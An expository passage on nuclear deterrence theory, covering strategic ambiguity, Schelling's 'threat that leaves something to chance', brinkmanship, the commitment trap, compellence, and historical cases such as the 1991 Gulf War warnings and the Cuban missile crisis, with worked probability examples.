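Defenders of ambiguity argue that even a small chance of retaliation can be enough to deter. In the earlier example, an attacker who stood to gain 10 and lose 100 held back if he thought retaliation more than about 9 percent likely. A government may therefore be able to deter him by persuading him that it might retaliate, even if it cannot persuade him that it would. William Cohen, Perry's successor, said in 1998 that ambiguity kept potential adversaries "unsure of what our response would be".

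The arithmetic is right, but it does not show that doubt deters better than certainty. The attacker weighs the harm by its probability, so the same threat deters him more if he is sure it will be carried out. Sagan makes this point against the common claim that deterrence needs uncertainty. Vagueness can help only a government that is unable or unwilling to make a firm threat believable. The probability of retaliation needed to deter an attacker also rises with his expected gain. If he expects to gain 50, he will hold back only if he puts that probability above one in three.

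Sagan lists five things an adversary can use to estimate the probability of retaliation: the interests at stake, the likely harm from counter-retaliation, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the response, and the damage to the leader's reputation if he fails to follow through. The adversary can judge the first four before the leader makes any threat, and he knows that leaders have reason to exaggerate. On this account, a threat adds credibility only by putting the leader's reputation at risk. A vague threat puts less of it at risk, so it should add less credibility.

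A second argument is that a vague line leaves the adversary no safe zone just below it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker can take a territory in ten steps, each worth 1 to him, and that he would lose 100 if punished at any step. If he knows that the line is at the fifth step, he takes four and stops. If he is sure that there is a line but thinks it equally likely to be at any of the ten steps, the first step carries a 10 percent risk. A gain of 1 justifies a risk of only about 1 percent, so he does not move. This advantage over a clear line counters the "salami slice" tactics that critics of the New Look predicted.

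The result changes if the attacker doubts that any line exists. Suppose he thinks there is a 5 percent chance of one somewhere among the ten steps. The first step then carries a risk of half a percent, which is worth taking, and each later step carries almost the same risk, so he takes all ten. The vague line stops him only if he thinks there is at least about a 10 percent chance that it exists.

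An adversary who would have stopped at a known limit may also cross a vague one by mistake, or may not know what would satisfy the other side. Lin-Greenberg (2026) writes in *The ambiguity spiral in Iran* that President Donald Trump has wavered over the purpose of the American war with Iran and over what the United States would consider a victory. He argues that this vagueness has done more harm than good, and that the administration must define its goals clearly to help reach a truce.

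The third argument is that ambiguity leaves the government making the threat more options. If an adversary defies the threat, a president who has promised nuclear retaliation must carry it out or back down in public, while one who has only hinted at it can choose a milder response. This is true, but the adversary knows it too, and so has a reason to doubt the threat.

### Schelling's objection

In 1960 Schelling argued that a government should as a rule threaten that it will act, not that it may. Saying that it may act implies that it may not, which is "to confess that one has kept the power of decision". The adversary then only has to work out what the government would prefer when the time came. If retaliation would be ruinous for both sides, he can guess that it would prefer to do nothing, particularly if he takes what he wants in moderate steps.

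The objection applies to the popular idea that a government should "keep the enemy guessing". Schelling thought the idea mistaken if the government remains free to decide whether to respond. A government that is unwilling to commit itself, or even to say that it will certainly retaliate, confirms the adversary's suspicion about its preferences. If the adversary goes ahead and the government does nothing, the government has not been caught bluffing, because it never promised to retaliate, but the adversary has still learned that it abstains when it has a free choice.

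Schelling thought uncertainty could deter when it came from events that the government did not fully control, but he objected to keeping the enemy guessing about "our own motivation".

The objection is strong when a government's preferences are easy to read. No amount of hinting at massive retaliation would worry Soviet leaders who knew the American payoffs, but they may not know them. A president may value a distant territory more than outsiders think, or believe that losing it would ruin his credibility everywhere. He may also not know what he would do, as Eisenhower told Harsch in 1955, and then the adversary cannot deduce it either.

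### An opponent of unknown resolve

Numbers make the reply easier to assess. Suppose some governments are resolute and would retaliate, while others are irresolute and would not. The attacker has the same payoffs as before, so he attacks when he thinks the chance of facing a resolute government is below about 9 percent. He initially puts that chance at 20 percent.

What an adversary learns from a threat depends on which governments make plain threats and which make vague ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 governments are resolute and 80 are not. Three-quarters of the resolute governments threaten plainly, a quarter of the irresolute ones bluff with a plain threat, and the rest of both groups speak vaguely. Then 5 resolute and 60 irresolute governments make vague threats, so a vague threat comes from a resolute government 5 times in 65. Suppose also that a resolute government responds to a small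 provocation half the time and an irresolute one never does.

| What the attacker has observed | Chance that the government is resolute | His choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | Holds back |
| A vague threat, where all governments speak vaguely | 20% | Holds back |
| A vague threat, where resolute governments usually speak plainly | 8% | Attacks |
| A plain threat, where resolute governments usually speak plainly | 43% | Holds back |
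| No threat, and one small provocation unanswered | 11% | Holds back |
| No threat, and two small provocations unanswered | 6% | Attacks |

The reply works if all governments speak vaguely, because the attacker then cannot tell whether he faces a resolute government or an irresolute one, and he holds back. The doubt he already had deters him, and the vague threat only leaves it in place. If resolute governments usually speak plainly, a vague threat is evidence of weakness, which is Schelling's objection stated in terms of probability. Vagueness is therefore most useful to an irresolute government, and only as long as resolute ones are vague too.

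Resolute governments sometimes have reasons to be vague, as American policy on Taiwan shows. War on the Rocks sets out the argument that Beijing is more likely to use force if Taiwan moves toward independence, and that Taiwan is more likely to make that move if it believes American military support is unconditional. It cites China's military exercises in 1996 and the near-crisis of 2007 over a Taiwanese referendum on joining the United Nations. A United States determined to defend Taiwan could still want to keep Taiwan unsure of its support, so Chinese leaders cannot treat American vagueness as proof that the United States would stay out.

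The attacker's initial doubt may also exist without any explicit threat. Strategists use the term existential deterrence for the caution that nuclear weapons inspire just by existing, because nobody can be certain that a nuclear power would not use them. Sagan notes that some critics of calculated ambiguity rely on this effect while also insisting that hints of nuclear retaliation have no credibility. These positions are hard to reconcile. If the effect is real, however, a government benefits from it without making a threat, so the value of a vague threat is only the deterrence it adds. Unanswered provocations can gradually reduce the attacker's doubt, as the last two rows of the table suggest.

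### Doubt about weapons

A government can also be vague about what weapons it has. This withstands Schelling's objection better, because an adversary cannot infer from the government's preferences whether a bunker contains weapons. Baliga and Sjöström (2008) studied this kind of ambiguity in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, using a game between a big power and a small one.

The small power decides whether to pay for a weapons program, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. The big power then decides whether to attack. Let *a* be the big power's gain from attacking an unarmed opponent, *c* the extra loss if the opponent is armed, and *d* the harm it expects from leaving an armed opponent alone. If it believes the opponent is armed with probability *p*, attacking is worth *a* − *pc* and holding back is worth −*pd*, so it attacks when *a*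 is greater than *p*(*c* − *d*).

Suppose *c* is 8 and *d* is 2. A big power that knows its opponent is unarmed attacks for any gain. If it knows the opponent is armed, it attacks only for a gain above 6. If it thinks the opponent is equally likely to be armed or unarmed, it attacks only for a gain above 3. An unarmed country that refuses inspections is therefore safe from every big power with less than 3 to gain, even though they would all attack if they knew it was unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström call this protection "deterrence by doubt", a phrase they take from a history of the Iraq war.

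Their more surprising result is that the big power can benefit too. If inspections reveal everything, a small country has a strong reason to build weapons, because they protect it from opportunists, big powers that would attack only an unarmed opponent. Without inspections, the big power's decision cannot depend on what the small country has. Weapons then help only if an attack comes anyway, so the small country is less likely to build them. The big power might prefer to inspect and promise not to attack an unarmed country, but it could not be trusted to keep the promise. Forgoing inspections also weakens the small country's reason to arm, and it requires no such promise.

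Baliga and Sjöström do not claim that this always holds. If a small country would not arm even when inspections exposed it, the big power does better without ambiguity. Doubt also causes mistakes. In the example, a big power that stands to gain between 3 and 6 attacks when the odds that its opponent is armed are even, and may end up fighting an armed opponent that it would have left alone had it known. These mistakes can make ambiguity bad for the small country even when it is good for the big one.

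Under the formula, doubt can also provoke an attack. If the big power fears that its opponent would share weapons with terrorists, *d* may exceed *c*, and a higher probability that the opponent has the weapons then makes attacking more attractive. This seems to fit Iraq. Baliga and Sjöström cite evidence that Saddam Hussein told his inner circle he had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. The United States invaded in 2003, after its government had argued that Iraq might pass such weapons to terrorists.

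### The warnings to Iraq in 1991

The best-known case of ambiguity about a response also involves Iraq. Before and during the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted to stop Saddam from using his chemical and biological weapons. Sagan reconstructs what American officials said and what they had decided. President George Bush and his advisers discussed the matter at Camp David on 24 December 1990. According to the memoir that Bush wrote with Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, nobody proposed using nuclear weapons, and Bush rejected using them even in reply to a chemical or biological attack.

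They kept this to themselves. Bush wrote to Saddam on 9 January 1991 that the United States would not tolerate the use of chemical or biological weapons or the destruction of Kuwait's oil installations, and that he would hold Saddam responsible for terrorist attacks on the coalition. Iraq would pay "a terrible price" for such actions. James Baker, the secretary of state, explicitly told the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the American people would demand vengeance and the United States would remove the regime. Baker later wrote that he had also deliberately left the impression that nuclear retaliation was possible.

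Other officials found it hard to keep to the official line. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, had privately proposed telling Baghdad outright that the United States would answer chemical weapons with nuclear ones. On 30 January he told reporters that the rules of the campaign would probably change if Saddam used weapons of mass destruction. Vice President Dan Quayle said he could not imagine Bush deciding to use nuclear weapons, then added that one never rules options out. Bush said on 5 February that he would leave the matter to "a very fuzzy interpretation". According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, Bush had apparently never told the Defense Department or the commanders planning the war that he had ruled out nuclear use.

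Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons. Wafic al-Samarrai, who had headed Iraqi military intelligence, later said that Saddam's advisers told him the Americans would reply with nuclear weapons. In 1995 other Iraqi officials credited the warning of 9 January. Baker and many analysts took this as proof that the policy had worked.

Sagan is not convinced, for three reasons. By 1995 it suited Saddam to look like a victim of Western nuclear threats. It also suited him to tell his commanders that he had acted to spare the Iraqi people a nuclear attack, rather than out of fear for his own position. Most tellingly, Bush's letter warned against several actions, and Iraq took two of them anyway. Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets, and Iraqi forces set fires throughout the Kuwaiti oil fields.

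So the letter's general warning of a terrible price was not enough. Chemical weapons were different because Baker had added a hint of nuclear retaliation and an explicit threat to remove the regime. Either could explain Iraq's restraint, and the record does not show which one did, so the case is weak evidence for ambiguity.

### The commitment trap

Sagan worried mainly about what would have happened if the threat had failed. In his view, a president who threatens nuclear retaliation creates a commitment to carry it out. If an adversary uses chemical weapons anyway, the president will feel he has to follow through to protect his reputation at home and the country's reputation abroad. Sagan calls this the commitment trap. The threat makes a chemical attack less likely, but it also makes nuclear use more likely if the attack comes. He thinks these effects cannot be separated, because fear of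 the commitment makes the threat credible.

If he is right, vagueness does not spare a leader from having to act. His best example is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962, President John Kennedy said that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, and that the United States would act if Cuba became able to attack the United States, but he did not say how. When American officials discovered the missiles in October, Kennedy told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." He thought that doing nothing after saying otherwise would increase the risks. His staff drafted a speech, which he never gave, announcing an air attack on Cuba and describing it as partly a way to show that the United States meant what it said.

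Kennedy plainly felt bound to act, but not in any particular way. He chose a naval quarantine, which his September statements allowed as easily as an air attack. Susan Martin made a similar argument about nuclear threats in *Correspondence* (2001), an exchange with Sagan. She argued that a government keeps its reputation as long as it punishes, whatever form the punishment takes, so a president who had hinted at nuclear weapons could answer a chemical attack with a devastating conventional one without damaging his reputation. Bush seems to have planned such a response in 1991, since he had ruled out nuclear retaliation and settled on removing the regime.

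Sagan and Martin's arguments pose a problem for defenders of ambiguity, because a vague nuclear threat becomes more credible only if it commits the president and so limits his freedom. Sagan recommended dropping the nuclear hint and promising prompt and devastating conventional retaliation, which a president would be willing to carry out. He also feared that the 1991 memoirs had made matters worse. Future presidents, knowing that adversaries had read about Bush's private decision, might feel they had to be more explicit to avoid seeming to bluff again.

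### Experiments with vague and explicit threats

Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *The “Commitment Trap” Revisited*, tested whether the American public would punish a president for backing down. They showed 1,001 American adults a fictional crisis in which a President Smith learned that North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. One group read only this. A second also read that the response would be "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" with all military options on the table. A third read that the United States would strike back with its nuclear arsenal. All participants then read that a North Korean chemical attack on Okinawa had killed 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and that Smith had responded with either a nuclear or a non-nuclear strike.

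Among people who read about the non-nuclear strike, approval of Smith was no lower after the vague threat than after no threat (*p* = 0.627). Approval was significantly lower after the explicit nuclear threat than after the vague one (*p* < 0.001). People who read the vague threat approved less of Smith if he used nuclear weapons than if he did not. Neither threat made respondents more likely to prefer nuclear use.

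These results support Martin's view over Sagan's on public opinion. A president who hints at nuclear weapons and then retaliates without them seems to lose no support among voters. But the results do not show that a president would feel free to do this, and Kennedy worried at least as much about Soviet opinion as about American opinion. Even "backing down" in the experiment meant a military strike, because Smetana and colleagues thought it unrealistic for a president to do nothing after such an attack. They therefore did not test the embarrassment of an empty threat.

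They also point out that if a president can drop a vague threat without losing anything, an adversary has less reason to believe it. In a small follow-up survey, however, the 151 respondents thought nuclear use only slightly more likely after the explicit threat than after the vague one, and the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.497). With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

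Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested credibility more directly, with the respondents as the targets of the threat. They surveyed British members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries, including Britain, not to take certain military actions to help Estonia. Some respondents, chosen at random, read an ambiguous threat that did not mention nuclear weapons, and others read an explicit nuclear threat, which in some versions an automated system would carry out.

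Respondents thought nuclear use more likely after the explicit threats and were more willing to give in to them, as Schelling's argument predicts. This result is fairly hard to dismiss as a quirk of public opinion, because Schwartz and Horowitz included legislators. Their evidence that automation adds further credibility was less consistent. Explicitness may have a drawback, though. Compared with the ambiguous threats, the automated nuclear ones made the public samples see Russia as more threatening and support more military spending.

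George Perkovich argues in *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century* that imprecise talk about nuclear weapons lets manipulators elicit more fear. This may be true of the talk around a threat, as when commentators treat an allusion as a warning. But it fits less well with the Estonian scenario, where vaguer threats had less effect on people.

Both experiments compare a threat that names nuclear weapons with one that does not, so they are evidence about ambiguity over how a government would respond. They do not vary which actions would trigger a response or whether the government would act at all. Britain in 1914 and Taiwan are cases of ambiguity about whether a government would act, and the evidence on them is mostly historical argument about what a clearer commitment would have done.

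## Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling objected to vagueness about what a government would choose to do. He made an exception for "the threat that leaves something to chance", because the government making it does not fully control whether it is carried out.

Schelling developed the idea in early 1959 to answer the doubt about massive retaliation. He was on sabbatical at RAND, a research organization that the US Air Force funded. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), a history of Schelling's early work on deterrence, quotes a letter in which he explained his answer to Brodie. He wrote that the United States did not need to threaten a general war "in cold blood" and could instead threaten to get both countries "somewhat dangerously involved", so that even prudence on both sides could not guarantee an escape at the last moment.

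### Where the chance comes from

Schelling had spent much of 1958 studying surprise attack, which increasingly looked like a problem of mistakes. By October 1957, the Strategic Air Command was putting up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert to keep them from being destroyed on the ground. Crews that had to leave that quickly would sometimes respond to false alarms. The RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter had proposed a safeguard called fail-safe, under which bombers would take off on a warning, fly to a set point and go on to their targets only if they received a special order. Wilson reports that when the National Security Council was briefed on the procedure in April 1958, Dulles asked whether Soviet leaders might mistake such a flight for a real attack and launch their own weapons. That month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described a scenario in which American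 and Soviet bombers met over the Arctic and each side concluded that the other had attacked.

Schelling saw that this danger could also deter. Suppose American forces go on alert whenever the Soviet Union acts aggressively, and Soviet leaders believe, as they often said, that alerts make accidental war more likely. Aggression then carries a risk of war even if no American president would ever choose to retaliate for it. The risk rises while Soviet leaders keep up the aggression and falls when they stop.

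False alarms are only one source of the risk. A machine may fail, or someone in the chain of command may panic or act out of malice. A third party may intervene. One government may misread the other's intentions, or may act because it correctly sees that the other has misread its own. Both may commit themselves to positions that neither will abandon, especially if backing down would leave their forces exposed for a time.

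Schelling did not think any of this required reckless or incompetent leaders. Even an orderly government with cool-headed leaders makes decisions imperfectly, because its members have different values and different estimates of the enemy. In a crisis, the outcome may depend on who is in the room, which studies the staff has finished and how forcefully one adviser argues. An officer with delegated authority may not decide as the president would have. Secrecy limits how much officials can prepare, and some preparations would mean admitting in advance that the president might have to break the law. Schelling concluded that no government has firm plans for all the important contingencies it can foresee.

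Eisenhower's government, with LeMay's outsized plan for attacking China, fits this description fairly well. If Eisenhower really could not say in advance what he would do about Quemoy, the Soviets and Chinese could not have found out by studying his preferences.

Schelling's threat is believable because it does not depend on anyone being willing to start a nuclear war. A Soviet leader might be certain that no American president would deliberately destroy Moscow over a small island, and still think that a fight over the island could end in nuclear war. To dismiss that possibility, he would need to be confident that his own government and the American government could both manage the crisis. American leaders would have no better reason to be confident of this than he had.

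The government need not announce the threat. No government wants to tell its citizens or its enemies that it is prone to false alarms, or that it is unsure how to get out of a confrontation. Schelling thought that such things were obvious without being stated. He also thought that the threat could arise unintentionally, as a by-product of the precautions that both sides take in a crisis.

### A threat with a probability attached

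Schelling had already examined a related question in a RAND paper on randomizing threats and promises. He asked why anyone would want to make a fractional threat, a threat to carry out a punishment with a probability below one. The reason is not obvious, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so an excessive threat hurts the person who made it only if it fails. A promise that works has to be kept, so someone who promises too much has to give more than was necessary.

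But threats sometimes fail. The threatener may have misjudged what the target wants, the message may not have reached the target, or the target may already have committed himself or be unable to comply. Schelling therefore included the chance of failure in a simple model in which the target moves first, choosing whether to comply or defy.

| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| The target complies | 0 | 1 |
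| The target defies and goes unpunished | 1 | 0 |
| The target defies and the threatener punishes him | −*X* | −*Y* |

*X* and *Y* are positive, so the punishment hurts both players. Each player's best outcome has a value of 1 and his second-best a value of 0, so the values cannot be used to compare one player's losses with the other's. Without a threat, the target defies and the threatener gets 0.

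Now suppose the threatener commits himself to punishing defiance with probability *π*. A target who defies gets 1 with probability 1 − *π* and −*X* with probability *π*, an average of (1 − *π*) − *πX*. Complying gives him 0, so the threat deters him if

*π* > 1/(1 + *X*).

This is the earlier threshold, *G*/(*G* + *H*), with a gain of 1 and a harm of *X*.

Let *P* be the chance that the threat fails anyway, for reasons that have nothing to do with *π*. With probability 1 − *P* it works and the threatener gets 1. With probability *P* it fails, and he loses *πY* on average. The threat is therefore worth

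(1 − *P*) − *PπY*.

It beats making no threat only if this is above 0, which requires

*π* < (1 − *P*)/(*PY*).

The value of the threat falls as *π* rises, so the threatener does best to set *π* just above the lowest level that deters.

In a hypothetical example where *X* is 9, *Y* is 19 and *P* is 0.1, *π* must be above 1/10 for the threat to deter and below 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, for it to be worth making. Threatening certain punishment would deter, but it is worth 0.9 − 1.9 = −1, so the threatener would do better to make no threat. With *π* at 0.11, the threat is worth about 0.69.

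The next table keeps *X* and *Y* the same and changes the chance of failure. Making no threat is worth 0 in every row.

| Chance that the threat fails anyway | Value of threatening certain punishment | Value of threatening punishment with probability 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.85 |
| 10% | −1.00 | 0.69 |
| 30% | −5.00 | 0.07 |
| 40% | −7.00 | −0.24 |

A threat of certain punishment is worth making only if the threatener is at least 95 percent sure that it will work. A threat that carries only some chance of punishment is worth making until the chance that it fails reaches about one in three. Beyond that, the threatener should make no threat, because any probability of punishment high enough to deter is too dangerous.

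The model assumes that *P* is the same whatever *π* is, which Schelling admitted was somewhat special. He compared this to dividing burglars into those who steal for money, whom high enough odds of arrest will certainly deter, and those who steal for fun, whom no odds will deter. If burglars instead vary by degrees, higher odds of arrest deter more of them, and the best *π* may be well above the minimum. The assumption fits better when a threat fails because it wasn't communicated, since a threat that never reaches the other side can't deter it at any *π*.

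Setting *π* just above the minimum is also risky when the threatener does not know *X* exactly. If the target would lose 8 from the punishment instead of 9, the minimum rises from 0.10 to about 0.111, and a threat at 0.11 fails to deter. A careful threatener would leave a margin and accept a somewhat higher chance of disaster.

A larger assumption is that the threatener is committed to the odds. Once the target has defied him, he gets 0 by doing nothing and loses *πY* on average by letting a lottery decide, so he would rather do nothing, however small *π* is. Dividing a large threat into smaller, probabilistic ones does not by itself make it more credible, although Wilson writes that Schelling thought it did. It does reduce how much the threatener must stand to lose by backing down for the threat to be believable.

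In the earlier example of a Soviet attack on a distant territory, the United States would lose 100 by retaliating and 10 by giving up the territory, or 30 with the damage to its reputation included. Suppose that it could instead respond in a way that carried an 11 percent risk of nuclear war, and that doing so would save its reputation even if the territory were lost. Its average loss would be about 20, with 11 from the risk of war and 8.9 from the likely loss of the territory. Running the risk is better than giving way and losing 30, and 11 percent is still enough to deter Soviet leaders. The reputational argument can therefore justify a risk of retaliation even though it fails to justify retaliating with certainty, provided that the government has some way of creating that risk.

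### The brink as a slope

One way to create a risk is to start carrying out the threat. In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Just saying that he might drive dangerously would achieve little, since the hitchhiker has no reason to believe him until the car speeds up. But once it does, they may crash before the hitchhiker understands and complies.

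Schelling added this danger to his model. Ignore the chance that the threat fails, and suppose instead that the punishment may happen even though the target is willing to comply, with a probability *kπ* that is a fixed fraction of *π*. The threat is then worth (1 − *kπ*) − *kπY*, which is above 0 only if

*π* < 1/(*k*(1 + *Y*)).

With *Y* at 19 and *k* at one-fifth, *π* must be below 0.25. With *k* at one-half, it must be below 0.10, which is also the minimum needed to deter, so no threat is worth making. The driver therefore needs to be able to vary the danger by degrees. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, he would never go that fast, and the hitchhiker would know it.

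Schelling made the same point with two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other will not believe him. If he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the other has to take him more seriously. The rocking has to be dangerous, because a pretense would be as unconvincing as the words. The threat works because he only has to choose to go on rocking, which is much easier to believe than that he would choose to drown.

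Schelling's account of brinkmanship follows from this. He pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper toward a chasm. A person standing on it may slip despite his best efforts and drag down an adversary roped to him. People usually picture the brink as the edge of a cliff instead, where a leader can stand firmly and decide whether to jump, so the adversary will doubt that he would. For Schelling, brinkmanship is deliberately creating a recognizable risk of war that neither side fully controls, in order to make the other side give way.

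In the model both players know *π*, but on Schelling's slope the ground is irregular, and neither the person standing there nor anyone watching can tell exactly how likely he is to slip or how much a few more steps would add to the danger. The risk the adversary perceives is what deters him, but both sides run the actual risk, and the two may differ greatly. A threatener would like his position to look more dangerous than it is. If the adversary underestimates the danger, both may run a real chance of disaster without either gaining anything.

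### Limited war as a source of risk

Schelling thought that limited war worked largely in this way, because any fighting between great powers makes general war more likely whether or not anyone decides on it. Strategists usually described limited war as a series of deliberate decisions. If the Soviet Union attacked on a modest scale, the West would choose to fight back on a modest scale. The Soviet Union would then have to give up or deliberately escalate, and at some point escalation would mean a jump to general war. Schelling accepted that wars might go this way.

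A threat of limited war therefore combines direct harm, such as casualties, expense, and loss of territory or prestige, with a greater danger of general war for both sides. If that added danger is large enough, a government can deter an attack even when it does not expect to win the local war. A garrison too weak for deterrence by denial may still deter by punishment, since fighting it would carry a small probability of a very large war.

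This makes limited war easier to threaten than massive retaliation, and less disastrous if the threat fails. If the United States threatens general war and the Soviet Union goes ahead anyway, the president must start the war or be caught bluffing. If he threatens a limited war, he can carry out the threat, and the Soviet Union can still withdraw before the war becomes general. Schelling was particularly concerned about an enemy who could not stop, perhaps because an ally or a local commander had acted without his permission. In that case, a president who had threatened a one-in-twenty chance of general war would still have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding it.

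Schelling conceded that too much safety weakens the threat. In the earlier example, a one-in-twenty chance of losing 100 would just stop an attacker who expected to gain 5, but not one who expected to gain 10. The more an enemy wants something, the more danger a government has to accept to protect it.

Schelling also questioned the general assumption among strategists that both sides in a limited war should do all they could to keep it limited. He thought that the side in danger of losing might do better to keep the risk of general war moderate but above zero. Announcements would not achieve this, because nobody would be frightened to hear that a government had been 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and was 7 percent ready today. The government would have to take actions that left everyone less sure that the war would stay under control, such as introducing new weapons, sending more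 troops, widening the area of fighting or taking on headstrong allies. Schelling preferred actions that could not be reversed, so that only the enemy's withdrawal would calm the situation. Otherwise both sides might wait to see which lost its nerve first.

He extended this reasoning to Berlin. If the Soviet Union cut off the roads to the city, the West could send an armored column. The column might achieve very little militarily, but it would confront Soviet leaders with the risk of a war that neither side wanted and that both might fail to prevent. This would have been one answer to Lisagor's question of March 1959 about what lay between a ground war and a nuclear one, although it would have needed some of the ground troops that Eisenhower thought useless in Europe. Schelling also believed that the landing of American troops in Lebanon in 1958 had succeeded because it was risky, but he gave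 little evidence for this opinion.

Two years later Schelling applied the argument to nuclear weapons. In June 1961 Khrushchev gave President Kennedy an ultimatum demanding that the Western powers leave West Berlin. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, asked outside consultants for advice and included a classified paper by Schelling in the president's weekend reading. According to Wilson, Schelling argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a limited war over Berlin, it should use them, and choose their targets, mainly to impress Soviet leaders with the risk of general war rather than to win a battle.

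Wilson traces this advice to Schelling's training as an economist in the 1940s, while some scholars have dismissed it as the fantasy of a man with too much faith in rational leaders. Schelling had built models in which a government could use sudden inflation to push an economy out of a slump, because the economy would settle into a new equilibrium after the shock. In 1958 he used similar mathematics to describe how the superpowers adjust to each other's chances of attacking by mistake. Wilson argues that Schelling could recommend a nuclear shock because he thought deterrence was a stable system that could absorb one.

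The mathematical resemblance is good evidence that Schelling reused his tools but weaker evidence about why he felt confident in 1961, and he never saw a connection. If Wilson is right, though, Schelling's advice assumed a system that reliably absorbs shocks. In such a system, a few nuclear explosions carry little danger of general war, so Soviet leaders who shared his confidence in it would have had less reason to back down.

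### Compellence and the roulette box

Deterrence uses a threat to keep someone from starting an action, while compellence uses one to make him act or stop acting. Ordering Khrushchev to stay out of West Berlin is deterrence, and ordering him to leave a place he already holds is compellence. Schelling later introduced the term "compellence" because English had no obvious counterpart to "deterrence". "Coercion" covered both kinds of threat, and the adjective from "compulsion" already meant something else.

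Deterrent and compellent threats differ in who has to make the next move. A driver who parks across a road leaves anyone coming the other way to decide whether to collide. A driver who finds the road blocked and threatens to ram the parked car still has to make that decision himself, and the owner of the parked car can wait for him to change his mind. To make the threat work, he has to drive so fast that he cannot stop in time and only the other driver can prevent the crash.

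Compellence also needs a deadline, which deterrence does not. A government that has laid a minefield can wait indefinitely, and hopes to. A government that wants an enemy to withdraw must say by when, or the enemy can keep putting it off. Schelling noted that too little time makes compliance impossible and too much makes it unnecessary. The demand is also usually harder to define, because "go back" does not specify how far, whereas "do not cross this line" is clear. If NATO had sent forces to relieve Budapest during the Hungarian rising of 1956, Soviet leaders could not have known whether giving way there would mean giving up all of Hungary.

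The threatening government must also persuade the target that it will leave him alone if he complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if staying put is safe, and every day that passes without a shot is evidence that it is. Someone told to move back a mile has no such evidence that he will not have to move back another. Making an adversary stop something he is already doing raises many of the same difficulties. The demand may be clear enough if the activity is a reconnaissance flight, but it is much harder to define or check if it is support for insurgents.

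These differences limit how large a compellent threat can be. A deterrent threat can be out of all proportion to what it protects, because nobody has to carry it out if it works. But a government often has to start carrying out a compellent threat before anyone believes it, and then live with the consequences while it waits. Schelling illustrated the problem with a scene from a pirate film. The captain puts a knife to a prisoner's throat to make him reveal where the money is. The mate laughs, because all three know that a man with a cut throat cannot tell them anything.

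One solution is to apply pressure that builds slowly. In June 1945, French troops were occupying a province in northern Italy and had announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Harry Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. No single day without supplies was worth fighting over, and the French withdrew.

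A nuclear power has no gentle way of threatening another with war, but it can repeatedly run a small risk of war. Schelling imagined a country subjecting its enemy and itself to a 1 percent risk of enormous disaster for every week that the enemy failed to comply. At that rate, the cumulative chance of disaster would reach almost 10 percent after ten weeks and about 41 percent after a year.

Schelling's ideal device was a little black box containing a roulette wheel that would spin once a day, with a known probability of setting off something that would unquestionably provoke total war. He would put the box down and show the Soviet government that it would keep running until his demands were met, and that he could do nothing to stop it. Because chance would determine whether war began, he would never have to choose war or persuade anyone that he was willing to. The daily odds would have to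 be low, since the box might go off while the Soviet government was still arranging to comply. A low probability is therefore necessary when a threat is already being carried out, not just a way to make the threat less dangerous.

The risk must also continue. If the wheel spun only once and nothing happened, the target would then have no reason to comply. If it keeps spinning, he can always reduce his remaining danger by complying. Suppose that he would lose 100 in a war and that the risk of war is 1 percent a week. Each week of defiance then carries an expected loss of about 1. He should give in at once if holding on for another week is worth 0.5 to him, but refuse if it is worth 2. In the second case he will have the same reason to refuse next week, because the spins he has survived do not change the odds of the next one.

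In theory, then, a box with fixed odds that nobody can stop should work at once or not at all. A target has reason to delay if it thinks the owner might turn the box off. This is probably why Schelling thought a more automatic device could be less dangerous, since it gives the enemy less reason to prolong the risk to test the owner's nerve. In practice, governments can usually stop what they have started. Schelling recognized that both sides would then face a war of nerves, but he thought this better than the alternative, in which the side demanding change loses if nobody does anything.

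He also described a version without the box. A European country with a modest nuclear force tells the Soviet Union to get out of Hungary or suffer terrible damage. The Soviet government ignores the threat because carrying it out would be suicidal. The country then sends one nuclear missile a day over Soviet territory, each set to explode at a random point, perhaps over a city or empty land, unless it is shot down first. The country never says that it will start a general war, and its leaders may do everything they can to prevent one. But nobody can be sure that they would succeed with missiles flying over Russia and the Soviet government responding as it feels it must. Schelling offered this as an analogy to show a danger that is harder to recognize in ordinary military pressure.

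### Why massive retaliation may have worked anyway

Schelling's argument offered people who had doubted massive retaliation an explanation for why it had not failed more visibly. If nobody believed that the United States would destroy Soviet cities over a minor attack, the Soviet Union might have been expected to make more minor attacks. Schelling suggested that an unspoken threat had backed the one Dulles announced. Even if Soviet leaders did not believe the United States would retaliate deliberately, they might have feared that their actions would trigger a war the United States did not intend.

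He thought this might also be true of Quemoy. Chinese and Soviet leaders could have been convinced that the Americans would do everything they could to keep a war over the island limited, and could have intended to do the same. They might still have held back because they thought no one fully understood how small wars become big ones, and so could not ignore the risk, even if it was small.

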